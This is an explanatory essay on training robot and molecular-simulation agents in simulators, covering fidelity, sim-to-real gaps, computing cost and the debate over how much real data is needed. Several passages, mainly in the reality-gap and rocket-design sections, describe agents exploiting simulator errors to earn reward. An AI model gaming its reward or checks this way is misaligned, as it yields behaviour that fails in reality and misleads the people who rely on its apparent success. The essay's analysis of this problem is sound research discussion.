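# Can simulators train general AI agents for physical and molecular work? Fidelity, calibration and computing cost

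## Training agents in simulators and what fidelity means

A simulator is a program that takes the state of a system and an action, and computes the next state and what an agent would observe of it. Engineers use simulators to test designs, and AI researchers also use them to train agents before letting them control a physical robot, a car or a laboratory instrument. For example, a robot hand needs to experience many slips to learn to recover when an object starts to slip. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) points out that a program can stage the slip a thousand times and that a simulated fall breaks no hardware.

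Every simulator approximates the real system, so an agent can learn behaviour that works only in the simulator. Fidelity is how closely a simulator matches the real system in the quantities a task depends on. Researchers disagree about whether current simulators have enough fidelity to train general agents, meaning agents that can do many kinds of physical or molecular work, partly because they disagree about how much is enough.

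### The training loop

Teaching a humanoid robot to walk illustrates the parts of training in a simulator. The Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, has 29 motor-driven joints. Its state at any instant consists of the angles and speeds of those joints, the position and velocity of the body, and the contacts between feet and ground. The observation is the part of this state that the robot's sensors pick up, with noise and delay. A policy, usually a neural network, turns observations into an action, here a target angle for each joint. The simulator calculates the resulting forces, advances the body by a fraction of a second, and returns a new state and a reward, which is a number that scores how well the robot did during that step.

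Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a G1 this way with a control step of 0.02 seconds. The heaviest positive terms in their reward are for moving and turning as commanded. The term for speed is exp(−‖c − v‖²/0.25), where c is the commanded velocity and v the actual one in metres per second, so a robot that does exactly as told earns 1 and a robot that misses by half a metre per second earns about 0.37. Other terms subtract for wasted energy, jerky commands and contact by any part other than the feet. Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error procedure that adjusts the policy to raise its expected total,

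$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where π is the policy, s and a are the state and action at step t, R is the reward, and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With 1,024 simulated robots running side by side, Choi and colleagues collected about 369 million steps, which comes to some 85 days of walking.

*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) describes training locomotion policies in that time on a single consumer graphics card. The simulated robots get a new speed command every ten seconds, one in five of which is to stand still, and an episode ends as soon as the torso hits the ground. The researchers also vary friction, mass and the delay between command and motion between simulated robots, and shove the robots at intervals. This technique, called domain randomization,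 is used because a policy that works in many slightly different simulated worlds may also work in the real one. Fast training matters because one round is seldom enough. Engineers run the policy on the hardware, find something the simulator has wrong, correct it and train again.

### Simulating molecules

Molecular dynamics applies the same step-by-step scheme to atoms. Take a box of water. The state is the position and momentum of every atom, and a function V gives the potential energy of any arrangement of them. In the common kind of model each chemical bond is a spring, with an energy proportional to (r − r₀)², where r is the bond's length and r₀ its length at rest; further terms cover the angles between bonds and the attraction and repulsion between atoms that share no bond. The force on an atom is the downhill slope of the energy,

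$$F_i=-\frac{\partial V}{\partial q_i},$$

with q the atom's position. When an oxygen–hydrogen bond stretches past r₀ the energy rises, and the force pulls the hydrogen back. The program changes each momentum by half a step's worth of force, moves the atoms, recomputes the forces and applies the other half.

The time step has to be tiny because bonds to hydrogen complete a vibration in about ten femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). *MDGYM* (Kumar, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) puts the longest safe step at about one femtosecond unless the program holds those bonds rigid. The usual rule, according to *ILVES* (2025), is at least five steps per vibration, and freezing the bond lengths allows a step of two femtoseconds. A microsecond of simulated time therefore takes around a billion steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. Reaching biologically relevant timescales takes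 a billion to a trillion steps, according to *Accelerators for Classical Molecular Dynamics Simulations of Biomolecules*.

The spring constants, rest lengths and electric charges in V make up a force field. Chemists derive them from experiments and from quantum-mechanical calculations on small molecular fragments. These calculations are more accurate than a force field but need far more computing time.

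An agent in this setting usually picks a material, a temperature and a force field, runs the simulation and reads off a property such as density or stiffness, rather than acting at each step. Kumar and colleagues gave language-model agents 169 such problems, and the best agent solved 21% of the easy ones. Newer models have since replaced those they tested, so this figure dates quickly. A simulation with an unphysical setting, such as a force field meant for another class of material, mostly runs to completion without an error message. The reference answers came from the simulators themselves, and any answer within 5% passed. Five human experts, given the structure files, came within that margin on 87 of 95 quantities. A high score would show that an agent can operate the simulator properly, but not whether the simulated water behaves like real water. An agent trained on such scores would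 learn to match the simulator's results, even where they are wrong.

### Reality gap and performance gap

Two different quantities often go by the name "gap". Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey, keep them apart. The reality gap compares environments. Its main part, the dynamics gap, is

$$G_{\text{dyn}}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{real}}\Big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\big\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big].$$

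T is the distribution of next states after action a in state s, and D is some measure of how far two distributions differ. The average runs over state–action pairs that occur in the real system. A second part does the same for observations, comparing what simulated and real sensors would report in the same state. The performance gap concerns one policy and compares its scores:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi)=\big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big|.$$

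A large reality gap can leave a small performance gap because the formula for the reality gap doesn't include a policy. If a simulator gets the friction of a robot's palms wrong by half, a policy that only walks will score the same in simulation and in reality. *Physical AI* describes a more extreme case, Real2Render2Real, a method that produces training data for robot arms from one video of a person handling an object. It copies the object's path from the video and switches collisions off, so it doesn't compute what the robot's actions would do. Policies trained on this data still matched policies trained on 150 demonstrations by human operators. The method works when the object's path defines the task, but fails when force matters.

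Training in a closer copy of the real scene can produce worse policies. *Physical AI* recounts another experiment, in which policies trained in one faithful digital copy of a room succeeded in the real room 25% of the time. Policies trained across a set of looser variants, which preserved the layout and how objects open or can be grasped, succeeded 90% of the time. These figures are real-world success rates, not performance gaps, but a builder who minimised only the reality gap would have chosen the single faithful copy and got the less successful policies.

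A simulator can be accurate in most situations and still train a policy that fails in reality. MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, lets touching bodies sink into each other very slightly to keep the computation smooth. This does no harm in most tasks, but in a tight-fitting insertion it can let a simulated part slide into place where the real part would jam. Training makes the problem worse because it reinforces whatever earns reward, including behaviour that relies on simulator errors. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) notes that an agent may seek out the small fraction of states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. Errors in these states barely affect the model's average error over real behaviour. Researchers call it simulator exploitation when a policy earns its reward through such an error. Small errors can also build up over a long task, and theory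 bounds the resulting loss in performance by the size of the error and the length of the task.

Experiments with learned models support this. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) found that a model's accuracy in predicting the next step does not always correlate with the performance of a controller built on it. A survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treats this finding as common. Aljalbout and colleagues cite work in which a model fitted closely around high-reward states performed better than one fitted evenly across all states.

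The performance gap can be small even when a robot performs badly. Aljalbout and colleagues define the aim of transfer as minimizing this gap. Taken literally, a robot that falls over immediately in both simulation and the real world meets that aim perfectly. Evaluations therefore need to report the real-world score alongside the gap.

### Four sources of infidelity

Some errors come from physics that the simulator leaves out. Robot simulators usually treat limbs as perfectly rigid and rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under load, so a real motor delivers less torque than the simulated one. Standard molecular dynamics treats chemical bonds as springs that cannot break, as *In pursuit of an accurate spatial and temporal model of biomolecules* notes, so it cannot simulate chemical reactions. Removing these structural errors requires a different model, because more accurate parameter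 values cannot supply the missing physics.

Wrong parameters are a milder problem because the equation is right and only a number in it is wrong, such as a mass, a coefficient of friction or the charge on an atom. Measurements can correct the number if they provide enough information about it, but grasps that never slip, for example, provide little information about sliding friction.

Coarse numerical resolution is the simulator error that more computing can fix. A simulator divides continuous motion into time steps and replaces complicated shapes with simple ones. In molecular dynamics, a slightly too long time step may sample the wrong arrangements of atoms without visibly breaking the simulation, and a simulation box that is too small distorts properties such as elasticity. *Physical AI* recommends replaying a sample of successful behaviours with a finer time step and discarding the ones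 that stop working, which requires no real data.

A simulator may also leave out situations the robot will face. Its equations may be correct for every scene it includes, while the robot's workplace contains objects, layouts or people that never appeared in training. Routine program settings can cause omissions that are easy to miss. For example, if the program restarts an episode whenever an object slips, the agent never practises picking it up again. Simulated humans are a persistent weakness because most follow fixed motion patterns with a few basic reactions.

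It is hard to tell from a failed trial what caused the failure. A correction fitted to one set of motions may compensate for an error elsewhere in the simulator, and exposing this requires tests at other speeds, loads and points of contact. A faulty success test can also look like a physics problem, for example when a program counts a plug as inserted because it reached the right depth, even though it would fall out of a real socket.

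### One task or many

The builder of a simulator for a single task knows what to get right. For walking, rigid bodies and a decent model of the ground provide much of what the simulator needs. The builder can check the few quantities that matter, and errors elsewhere are harmless as long as the policy stays away from them. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) makes a similar point about learned models, that fitting one too narrowly to a single policy's data is tolerable while the task stays the same but becomes a critical fault when the environment changes.

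A general agent has to handle tasks that nobody had in mind when the simulator was built. If the walking robot has to fold a shirt, route a cable or slice a tomato, the simulator must model cloth, twisting and soft tissue, none of which it needed for walking. The average in the reality-gap formula also can't be specified for unknown tasks, because nobody can list the state–action pairs that would occur in real operation. A simulator calibrated on one policy's behaviour can remain inaccurate for state–action pairs that policy never visited.

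Adaptive agents may be part of the answer. Some policies infer current conditions, such as a heavier load, from the last few moments of experience and adjust. But learning to do so requires training data in which loads change, so the simulator must still cover a wide range of conditions.

### Three grades of adequacy

*The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025), Nan Jiang's essay on reinforcement learning (RL), describes a misunderstanding about a project to optimise a wireless network. Jiang proposed building a simulator first, but his collaborator objected that modelling the reflections of radio beams would be a huge research project. Both were right about what their own simulators required, but they had different uses in mind. The collaborator was thinking of a replica good enough to train the final policy. Jiang had in mind a crude sandbox for finding faults in the training procedure,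 and he would throw away the policy trained in it.

A simulator's adequacy for training agents has three grades. The grade depends on the task, so the same physics engine can have different grades for walking and for folding laundry.

The lowest grade of fidelity is useful early practice. Practice in the simulator must make later training, in a better simulator or in the real world, faster or more successful than it would be for an agent that had only the later training. A simulator can reach this grade even if its physics is deliberately wrong. Choi and colleagues tilted gravity by five degrees early in training, as if the robot were walking downhill, and then restored it, leaving roughly 44% of training under normal conditions. In simulation, at a commanded speed of one metre per second, the full method cut the energy needed per distance by 9.7%. Extra reward terms without the tilt cut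 it by about 5.9%, so the tilt accounts for the smaller share of the saving. On the physical robot, the saving was 16.3% when the method also used recorded human motion. Without those recordings it was 4.5%, which is within the spread between trials.

A simulator is good enough for deployment if a policy trained in it works in the real world after developers use a modest number of real measurements to correct the simulator or finish training the policy. That number should be far smaller than training without the simulator would require, and ideally zero. Proving this takes a real-world score from trials that weren't used for fitting or for choosing the policy. Simulators for walking come close to being good enough in this sense, though the published evidence is often weaker than such a score. Seo and colleagues show their robots completing real motions, including a dance of more than two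 minutes, but their learning curves record simulated reward.

A simulator can replace experiment only if people can act on its output without checking it, whether that output is a predicted material property or a verdict that a policy is safe to release. Its errors on new cases must therefore be known beforehand and small enough for the decision at hand. The kind of accuracy needed also depends on the decision. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which measures whether policies that score higher in simulation also score higher in reality. If a simulator overestimates every policy's score by 20 points, the correlation is perfect, but the gap between simulated and real scores is 20 points for every policy. That simulator can replace experiment for picking the best of ten policies, but not for judging whether the best one is good enough.

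## The case that simulation can do most of the training

Some researchers and companies expect agents to do most of their learning in simulators, with real trials used only to check the result and make final adjustments. They think simulators can become good enough to prepare agents for deployment in many kinds of physical work, and some think the same about work with molecules and cells. Their reasoning starts from board games, where programs that learned by playing against themselves now beat the best human players.

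### From chess to physics

Isaac King, a reader of the newsletter Understanding AI, made the argument in a long comment. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter, later quoted it in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. Lee summarizes King's proposal as simulating the physical world and training a neural network on the results.

In his comment on Understanding AI, King begins with the success of self-play, in which a program trains on games against itself. Older chess programs relied on rules of thumb written by people, such as counting a rook as five points. King points out that nothing in the rules of chess gives a rook that value, and that players arrived at it through long experience. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned its own way of judging positions. Its network takes a position and returns a set of promising moves and an estimate of who will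 win. A search then explores those moves several turns ahead and usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone. After the games, the network is trained to predict the search's choices and the final results more closely, and the improved network plays the next round. King writes that nine hours of this training were enough for AlphaZero to beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program.

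His second premise is that the physical world also "follows a set of relatively simple deterministic rules called 'physics'", so a program could in principle compute what each action leads to. King accepts that the world offers vastly more possible moves than a chessboard, but chess was already too big to search exhaustively. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so five moves by each side can unfold in nearly three million billion ways, and programs examine only a tiny fraction of them. King doesn't see hidden information as a barrier either, and cites programs that play StarCraft and Dota 2, video games in which players can't see everything their opponents do. A planner in such a game assigns probabilities to what it can't see and picks the move with the highest expected value. King thinks military planning is the same kind of problem on a larger scale.

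The last step is to build the simulator and let the agent practise in it, and here King's version differs from Lee's summary. King agrees that a hard-coded physics simulation of a person, or even of a single molecule, would take too much computing. He has in mind a learned simulator, a neural network trained on data to predict the outcomes of physics and chemistry experiments. He mentions the Large Hadron Collider, which produces more than a petabyte a day, as a possible source of training data. This makes the argument depend less on computing power and more on measurements, because the network has to learn its rules from recorded experiments. The measurements also have to be relevant to the task, and records of particle collisions contain very little information about tasks such as folding a shirt.

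### Rules, starting conditions and computing cost

A chess program has access to the exact rules and the whole position, and can calculate the next position with very little computation. King's argument depends on something close to all three being true in the physical world.

Some physical systems have exact rules. Schrödinger's equation describes the electrons in ordinary molecules very accurately. Engineers model the friction between a rubber fingertip and a wet glass using approximate formulas with measured coefficients, and no formula of comparable quality predicts how a person reacts when a robot steps into their path. The rules can include chance, though King describes them as deterministic. A simulator can generate random events, and self-play has produced expert backgammon programs despite the dice.

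Starting conditions are harder to come by than in chess because a robot can't see the weight of a closed box or the wear in its own gears. Domain randomization and adaptive policies make exact values less important for training. Prediction over long periods is more demanding. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, and the time for which a forecast stays useful is roughly

$$t\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0},$$

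where δ₀ is the error in the starting state, Δ is the largest error the task tolerates and λ is the rate of growth. If errors double every second, measuring the start ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only 3.3 seconds. A policy that looks and corrects itself fifty times a second can often live with this. A plan that someone has to fix in advance, such as a chemical process that runs overnight, may not be able to.

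The amount of computation needed varies enormously between systems. Rigid-body simulators of walking robots need so little that a thousand copies can run at once. An exact quantum calculation is infeasible even for table salt. One sodium and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them, each with three coordinates, and the full quantum description needs a value for every combination of positions. Even with only ten grid points per coordinate, that is 10⁸⁴ values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram describes a further limit called computational irreducibility. Even when scientists know the rules of a system, the only way to find out what it does may be to apply them step by step. That is acceptable when each step needs little computation and the task is short, but it is a serious problem for molecular dynamics because the time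 steps are so short.

### Cheap and varied practice

Supporters of simulation need only a much weaker condition than those above. A simulator has to be good enough for the skills an agent learns in it to work in the real world. Lee rejects King's conclusion but accepts this point in Understanding AI, citing, with some caveats about the real-world result, a robot hand that OpenAI trained in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube. The trained policy can also use feedback to correct for some of the simulator's remaining error.

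Cost is the most practical argument for simulation. Language models could train on text that was already on the internet, but somebody has to produce robot experience on hardware. According to World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), people must put the objects back after each attempt, recover from failures and maintain the machines. A simulator resets itself, runs many copies in parallel and can repeat a difficult moment as often as training requires. It also gives the learner information that is hard to get from a real robot, such as exact contact forces and what would have happened after a different action. When World Labs compared versions of a policy for handing a cube from one robot arm to the other, it ran 2,000 simulated trials of each version and 100 real ones.

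World Labs concludes that simulation can be "a primary source of training experience" for real-world robots, rather than only a supplement to hardware data. It reports that policies trained entirely in simulation, with "zero real-world training data", handled cables, test tubes and other objects on real robots. Building the simulators did require real data, however. World Labs builds each one from recordings of the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and demonstrations of the task, then checks it by running the same actions in the simulator and on the real robot. Simulation therefore reduces the real data needed by reusing one set of recordings for thousands of variations, and the size of the reduction depends on how many recordings each new task needs.

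Self-play also keeps chess games challenging without anyone designing them, because a program's opponent improves as the program does. A simulated kitchen doesn't get harder by itself. Google DeepMind (2024) said a shortage of rich and varied training environments had held back more general embodied agents, meaning agents that act through a real or simulated body. It proposed generating the environments with a neural network, and introduced Genie 2, a learned simulator that generates interactive worlds. Announcing the next version, Genie 3, Google DeepMind (2025) called such models "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence) because agents could train in them on an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated worlds. According to the abstract of a conference talk, NeurIPS's *Genie 3*, a user can also change a world by text prompt while it runs, so a trainer could add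 a spill or an obstacle.

An unlimited number of worlds is useful for training only if the worlds behave correctly where it matters. If a network generates a million kitchens with the same error in friction, the agent will learn that error. The chess analogy doesn't cover this problem because every game of self-play uses the true rules.

World Labs and Google DeepMind both have a commercial interest in the claim. SceniX, the robotics simulation company that developed the World Labs system, joined World Labs a week before the results were published. World Labs presents the system as something robotics teams can use now, and it chose which tasks to show. Google DeepMind builds the Genie models. Their interest doesn't make their reasoning wrong, but the argument that data is scarce would be stronger if it came from a source with no commercial interest.

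Lee had written that nobody can know whether a simulated rocket includes the right simplifications without launching a real one. An unsigned reply in the comments on the Understanding AI article that King was answering points out that engineers get skyscrapers right the first time, without building prototypes and watching them collapse. The writer asks why, if enough data and planning can reduce the number of tests to one, they can't reduce it to zero. The example shows that past measurements can replace new tests. But the designers of a skyscraper choose a structure whose behaviour they can calculate and add a safety margin for what they can't, while a robot that tidies strangers' kitchens can't choose the objects it handles. The reply also makes a more modest claim, that a very capable AI would only need to make do with few tests and run them quickly. That claim is enough to support the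 view that simulation can do most of the training.

### The learnability conjecture

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks a neural network like King's simulator can usually learn how nature behaves with a reasonable amount of computing. At the end of his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), he conjectured that any pattern found in nature "can be efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm". A classical algorithm runs on an ordinary computer, not a quantum one, and in computer science "efficiently" usually means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

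Hassabis's main example is protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and a typical chain could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes. Trying them one by one would take longer than the age of the universe, yet real proteins fold within milliseconds. He infers that the energies of the possible shapes must have a structure that guides the chain to the right one, and that a neural network can learn this structure from examples. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned it well enough to predict protein shapes in 2020 with an average error below the width of an atom.

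Hassabis explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*) why he expects the same elsewhere. Evolution shaped proteins, weathering shaped mountains, and the orbits of planets are the ones that lasted. He calls this "survival of the stablest" and argues that what survives is far from random, so there should be a pattern to learn. He also named possible exceptions to the conjecture. Factoring large numbers may have no pattern to exploit, and chaotic systems could be difficult because their end state depends so closely on where they started. He said he had meant the lecture to be a little provocative.

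Complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much computing a problem takes, gives some reason for caution. The mathematician Gil Kalai points out in *The Quantum Computer Puzzle (Expanded Version)* (2016) that learning a process from examples can be intractable even when running the process is easy. Finding the lowest-energy state of a physical system is also hard in general, and so is finding a state that is merely stable for a while. Natural systems often reach such states anyway, so they may be special cases. This fits Hassabis's conjecture, which covers only natural patterns, but it doesn't establish that all of them are easy. In *The Argument against Quantum Computers, the Quantum Laws of Nature* (2020), Kalai suggests that, for a restricted class of quantum systems, this kind of learnability may help explain why people can understand natural processes at all.

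Hassabis has since put more weight on computation done in advance. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a published conversation, Hassabis and Manyika (2026) describe neural networks as using massive amounts of "precompute", after which each answer is quick and approximately right. This would suit agent training very well, because a developer would use a lot of compute once to build a learned simulator, then run it for billions of steps that each need little compute.

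The conjecture leaves open where the examples come from. In his lecture, Hassabis lists several criteria for a problem suited to AI, one of which is plenty of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 protein structures that biologists determined over several decades, which Hassabis describes as just about enough. No comparable collection exists for most materials and most household objects. AlphaFold 2 also predicts a single finished shape, whereas a simulator for training agents has to predict the result of each action, including foolish ones that nobody has recorded.

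In the conversation, Hassabis describes a project closer to that requirement, a virtual cell in which scientists could run experiments perhaps orders of magnitude faster than at the bench. He would start with one chain of reactions and go on to a yeast cell. Scientists would explore in the simulator and use the laboratory to validate results. Hassabis also heads Isomorphic Labs, which applies this work to drug discovery, and his interviewer, James Manyika, is a senior executive at Google, so this too is an insider's account.

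### Better approximations from better AI

AI could also improve the simulators themselves, so present simulators may be a poor guide to future ones. Exact quantum calculations are possible only for the smallest systems, so chemists and physicists use approximations. The most widely used is density functional theory (DFT), which replaces the joint description of all the electrons with their overall density. One part of the energy, which accounts for how electrons avoid one another, has no known formula that is both exact and practical, so researchers have proposed many approximate ones. There is little reason to believe they have found the best one. A more capable AI could search for better general formulas, or devise one for a single class of materials. The improved simulator could then train better agents, some of which might help build the next simulator.

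AlphaFold is the usual precedent. Hassabis showed in his lecture that progress in the international competition for predicting protein structures had been slow for about a decade before DeepMind entered. Researchers had good reasons to think the problem was extremely hard, but a network that learned from data still overtook their methods. Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern the worst cases as the problem grows, so they don't rule out good approximate answers or quick solutions to many of the cases people care about. Similarly, a simulator doesn't have to solve Schrödinger's equation exactly to train a useful agent.

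For simulation to do most of the training, there must be a better approximation that someone can afford to run. Any fixed amount of computing limits how accurate an approximation can be, and nobody knows how far current methods are from that limit. Protein folding may have been an unusually favourable case, so success there doesn't show that the electrical properties of a new semiconductor will be as easy to predict.

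The AI also needs a way to tell whether its new approximation is better. A network trained only on DFT results can run much faster than DFT, but it has no information for correcting DFT's errors. That information has to come from experiments or from more accurate calculations, which are practical only for small systems. AlphaFold's developers had measured structures for training and a competition that tested their predictions against experiment. An AI looking for a better model of friction or battery chemistry would also need measurements of that quality, though it might need far fewer than people have needed so far if it chose its experiments well.

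## The case that real-world data must lead, and the views in between

An AI that invents a new simulator still needs real-world measurements to find out whether the simulator is better than existing ones. Researchers who doubt that simulation can do most of the training build on this point. Few of them think simulators are useless, but they argue that information about the world has to come from measuring it, that collecting it is slow, and that more practice in a simulator can't make up for what the simulator leaves out.

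### Failures nobody anticipated

In his answer to King in Understanding AI, Lee argues that for many problems gathering real data is "an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation". He imagines an AI that designs a rocket by building and launching simulated ones. Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so the simulator's builders must decide what to leave out, and to decide well they have to know how rockets fail. For example, someone may order a part that can't withstand the temperature, fuel may slosh in its tank and push the rocket off course, or the pre-launch checklist may lack a step. A programmer could add any of these to the simulator, but an engineer who understood the problem that well could probably fix the rocket itself. The simulator is likely to omit the failures nobody has thought of yet, which are the dangerous ones.

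Training can turn such an omission into a worse design. An agent rewarded for making a rocket lighter will remove whatever the simulated flights don't need. If the simulator treats the fuel as a weight fixed in place, the agent will remove the baffles, the plates inside the tank that keep fuel from sloshing.

Lee also objects that the starting conditions are often unknown. A military planner may not know how many troops the other side has, what secret weapons it holds or how good its morale is, and can't deduce any of this from first principles. King's answer to hidden information was to assign probabilities and choose the plan with the best expected result. For a plan a, that means calculating

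$$P(\text{success}\mid a)=\sum_{s} b(s)\,P(\text{success}\mid s,a),$$

where b(s) is the probability the planner gives to each possible starting state s. A better simulator improves the second factor, but only observation improves b. Suppose a plan always works if the other side lacks a certain weapon and always fails if it has one. A planner who thinks the two cases equally likely will calculate a 50% chance of success, and perfect physics won't change that figure.

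Predicting people is even harder. Lee writes that to simulate a police officer directing traffic, a program would have to simulate the officer's brain as well as his body. Waymo's driving simulator draws on tens of millions of miles of real driving, but even it has to simplify how people behave. Similarly, in *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, Jiang limits training in a replica to problems for which an accurate simulator is feasible, and says that one may not be feasible for the psychology and biology of human behaviour.

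Lee's rocket argument is weaker where the simulator uses general equations. If the simulator models the fuel as a liquid, sloshing appears in the simulated flights even if nobody thought of it. The equations of fluid flow are based on a long history of measurements, and a designer can reuse them without destroying a rocket. The argument still fully applies to physics the builders decided to leave out and to human error, such as a missing checklist step, which doesn't follow from any equation.

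In an unsigned comment on Understanding AI, apparently King's reply, the writer concedes most of the principle, expecting a superintelligent AI to run more accurate and efficient simulations than human engineers do but saying it "will certainly still need external data". The two sides still disagree about how much better its simulations would be (for example, whether a new rocket would need one test flight or fifty), and neither offers a number.

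### Known laws and unaffordable calculations

King relies on the laws of physics being simple, but computational physicists have had the equation for the electrons in a solid for about a century and still can't reliably calculate some of the solid's basic properties. One is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in the material can't have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. The fastest common approximations can get it wrong by a factor of two, and more accurate ones take far longer.

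This also exposes a weakness in Hassabis's conjecture that learning algorithms can model natural patterns "efficiently", because a method can meet the computer science definition of efficiency and still be too slow to use. If a method's running time grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons, a material with ten times as many electrons takes 10,000 times as long, so a one-hour calculation becomes one of almost fourteen months.

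Even an exact method could give wrong predictions for a real sample, because calculations usually describe an ideal crystal. A real block of silicon contains impurities and defects, and someone has to measure its temperature and pressure. Replacing one silicon atom in a million with phosphorus raises the conductivity at room temperature roughly a millionfold, so a program that solved Schrödinger's equation perfectly for pure silicon would underestimate the conductivity of the doped silicon by about that factor.

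Approximate calculations are still useful, because many decisions tolerate large errors. A chemist with thousands of candidate materials can discard most of them with a rough calculation, run a slower one on the rest, and make only the last few in the laboratory. Unknown impurities can also be manageable. Chip makers control them closely, a sample's conductivity is quick to measure, and an agent can train on simulated samples with many different impurities and learn to measure before it acts. The computational argument is strongest against the idea that an AI could skip measurement altogether, which would require a simulator good enough to replace experiments.

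### Substitutes for robot data

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at Berkeley and a co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, argues in his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI* that substitutes for real robot data can supplement it but can't replace it. These substitutes include simulation, videos of people and recordings made with hand-held grippers. His objection would hold even if computing were free. A substitute works best where the model can't distinguish it from real data, and stronger models are better at distinguishing the two. Developers can try to hide the differences, but doing so withholds information the model could otherwise use.

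A short calculation shows why telling them apart matters. Suppose a network learns to imitate demonstrations, some simulated and some real. With unlimited data, its best prediction of the action a after an observation o is

$$p(a\mid o)=p(\text{real}\mid o)\,p_{\text{real}}(a\mid o)+p(\text{sim}\mid o)\,p_{\text{sim}}(a\mid o).$$

Suppose half the demonstrations are simulated. If the network can't distinguish a real camera image from a simulated one, both kinds of demonstration contribute equally to its prediction. If it identifies the real image with 99% confidence, the simulated demonstrations contribute only 1%, and the network has in effect learned two separate skills. Simulated data can still supplement the limited real data, because the network uses many of the same internal features for both. Training on simulated mugs, for example, can help it recognise real ones.

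Readers of the essay raised good objections. One pointed out that a tennis player can develop most of the skill through drills before facing real opponents, so the interesting question is how much real play is needed. Another suggested that domain randomization and better image generation might keep simulated scenes indistinguishable from real ones, if simulators improve faster than models get better at spotting them. The same reader proposed an experiment that would raise the share of synthetic data step by step to see whether test performance falls. Levine said quite a few readers had called the essay either obviously right or obviously wrong, in about equal numbers.

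A policy trained only in simulation avoids this problem because it has no real data to distinguish from the simulated data. But its developers have to hope that reality falls within the range of variations it was trained on.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Levine in an interview why robots can't learn from simulators as pilots do. Levine answered that a pilot uses the simulator in order to fly a real aircraft and knows that passengers' lives will depend on it, whereas a model trained on several kinds of data has no such goal and treats the simulator as one more thing to master. He expects models with a strong foundation in real data to make better use of simulation, much as language models benefit from synthetic text after training on large amounts of human writing. This fits with the essay, because a capable model will notice that a simulator isn't reality but, with the right objective,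 can still learn whatever carries over to the real world.

Levine also told Patel that synthetic experience "doesn't allow you to learn more about the world", although it lets an agent rehearse and compare possible actions. This is convincing for a simulator learned from the agent's own data, since that data already contained the information. A physics engine is different because people have written laws of motion into it that the agent may not have learned. Levine grants that engineers have traditionally used simulators in this way, but he thinks good learned models will probably come to capture the fine details better than people do.

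Physical Intelligence trains its models on data from real robots, so Levine has a commercial interest in this argument, just as World Labs has a commercial interest in the opposite argument.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Bharadhwaj (2024) makes the broadest argument against simulators for robot hands and arms. He argues that scaling up simulation is neither necessary nor sufficient for robots to perform general-purpose manipulation in the real world while complying with human preferences. These are separate claims, and different evidence bears on each.

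A general robot trained without simulation would prove that simulation isn't necessary, but nobody has built one. One partial example is a laundry-folding robot, trained by imitation, that Levine described to Patel. It accidentally picked up two T-shirts, began folding one, and threw the other back in the bin when it got in the way. Its developers hadn't expected this. Whether this approach extends to most household work depends on how much data companies can collect. According to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything*, the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks contains only 3,500 hours.

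Some encouraging results from the past year challenge the claim that simulation isn't sufficient. *MolmoB0T* (2026) notes that earlier manipulation policies trained on simulated data either needed further training for each task or could do only a few basic ones. Its developers at the Allen Institute for AI tried to overcome the reality gap through variety, generating 5,704 hours of simulated robot motion in 94,200 environments, an average of less than four minutes per environment. Understanding AI reports that the resulting policy could do several real tasks with rigid objects, such as putting an apple on a plate. The developers didn't attempt tight insertions, cloth, rope, food or liquids, which they describe as an open challenge.

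*Genie Sim 3.0* (2026) compares policies trained on real and simulated demonstrations. With 500 demonstrations of each kind, the policies trained on real data did better in the real world. When the simulated set was increased to 1,500, the policies trained on it did better on all four tasks. One real demonstration was therefore worth between one and three simulated ones, so simulation would be the better purchase if a simulated demonstration cost less than a third as much as a real one. But the simulator's own developers made the comparison, and it doesn't show how well 1,500 real demonstrations would have worked.

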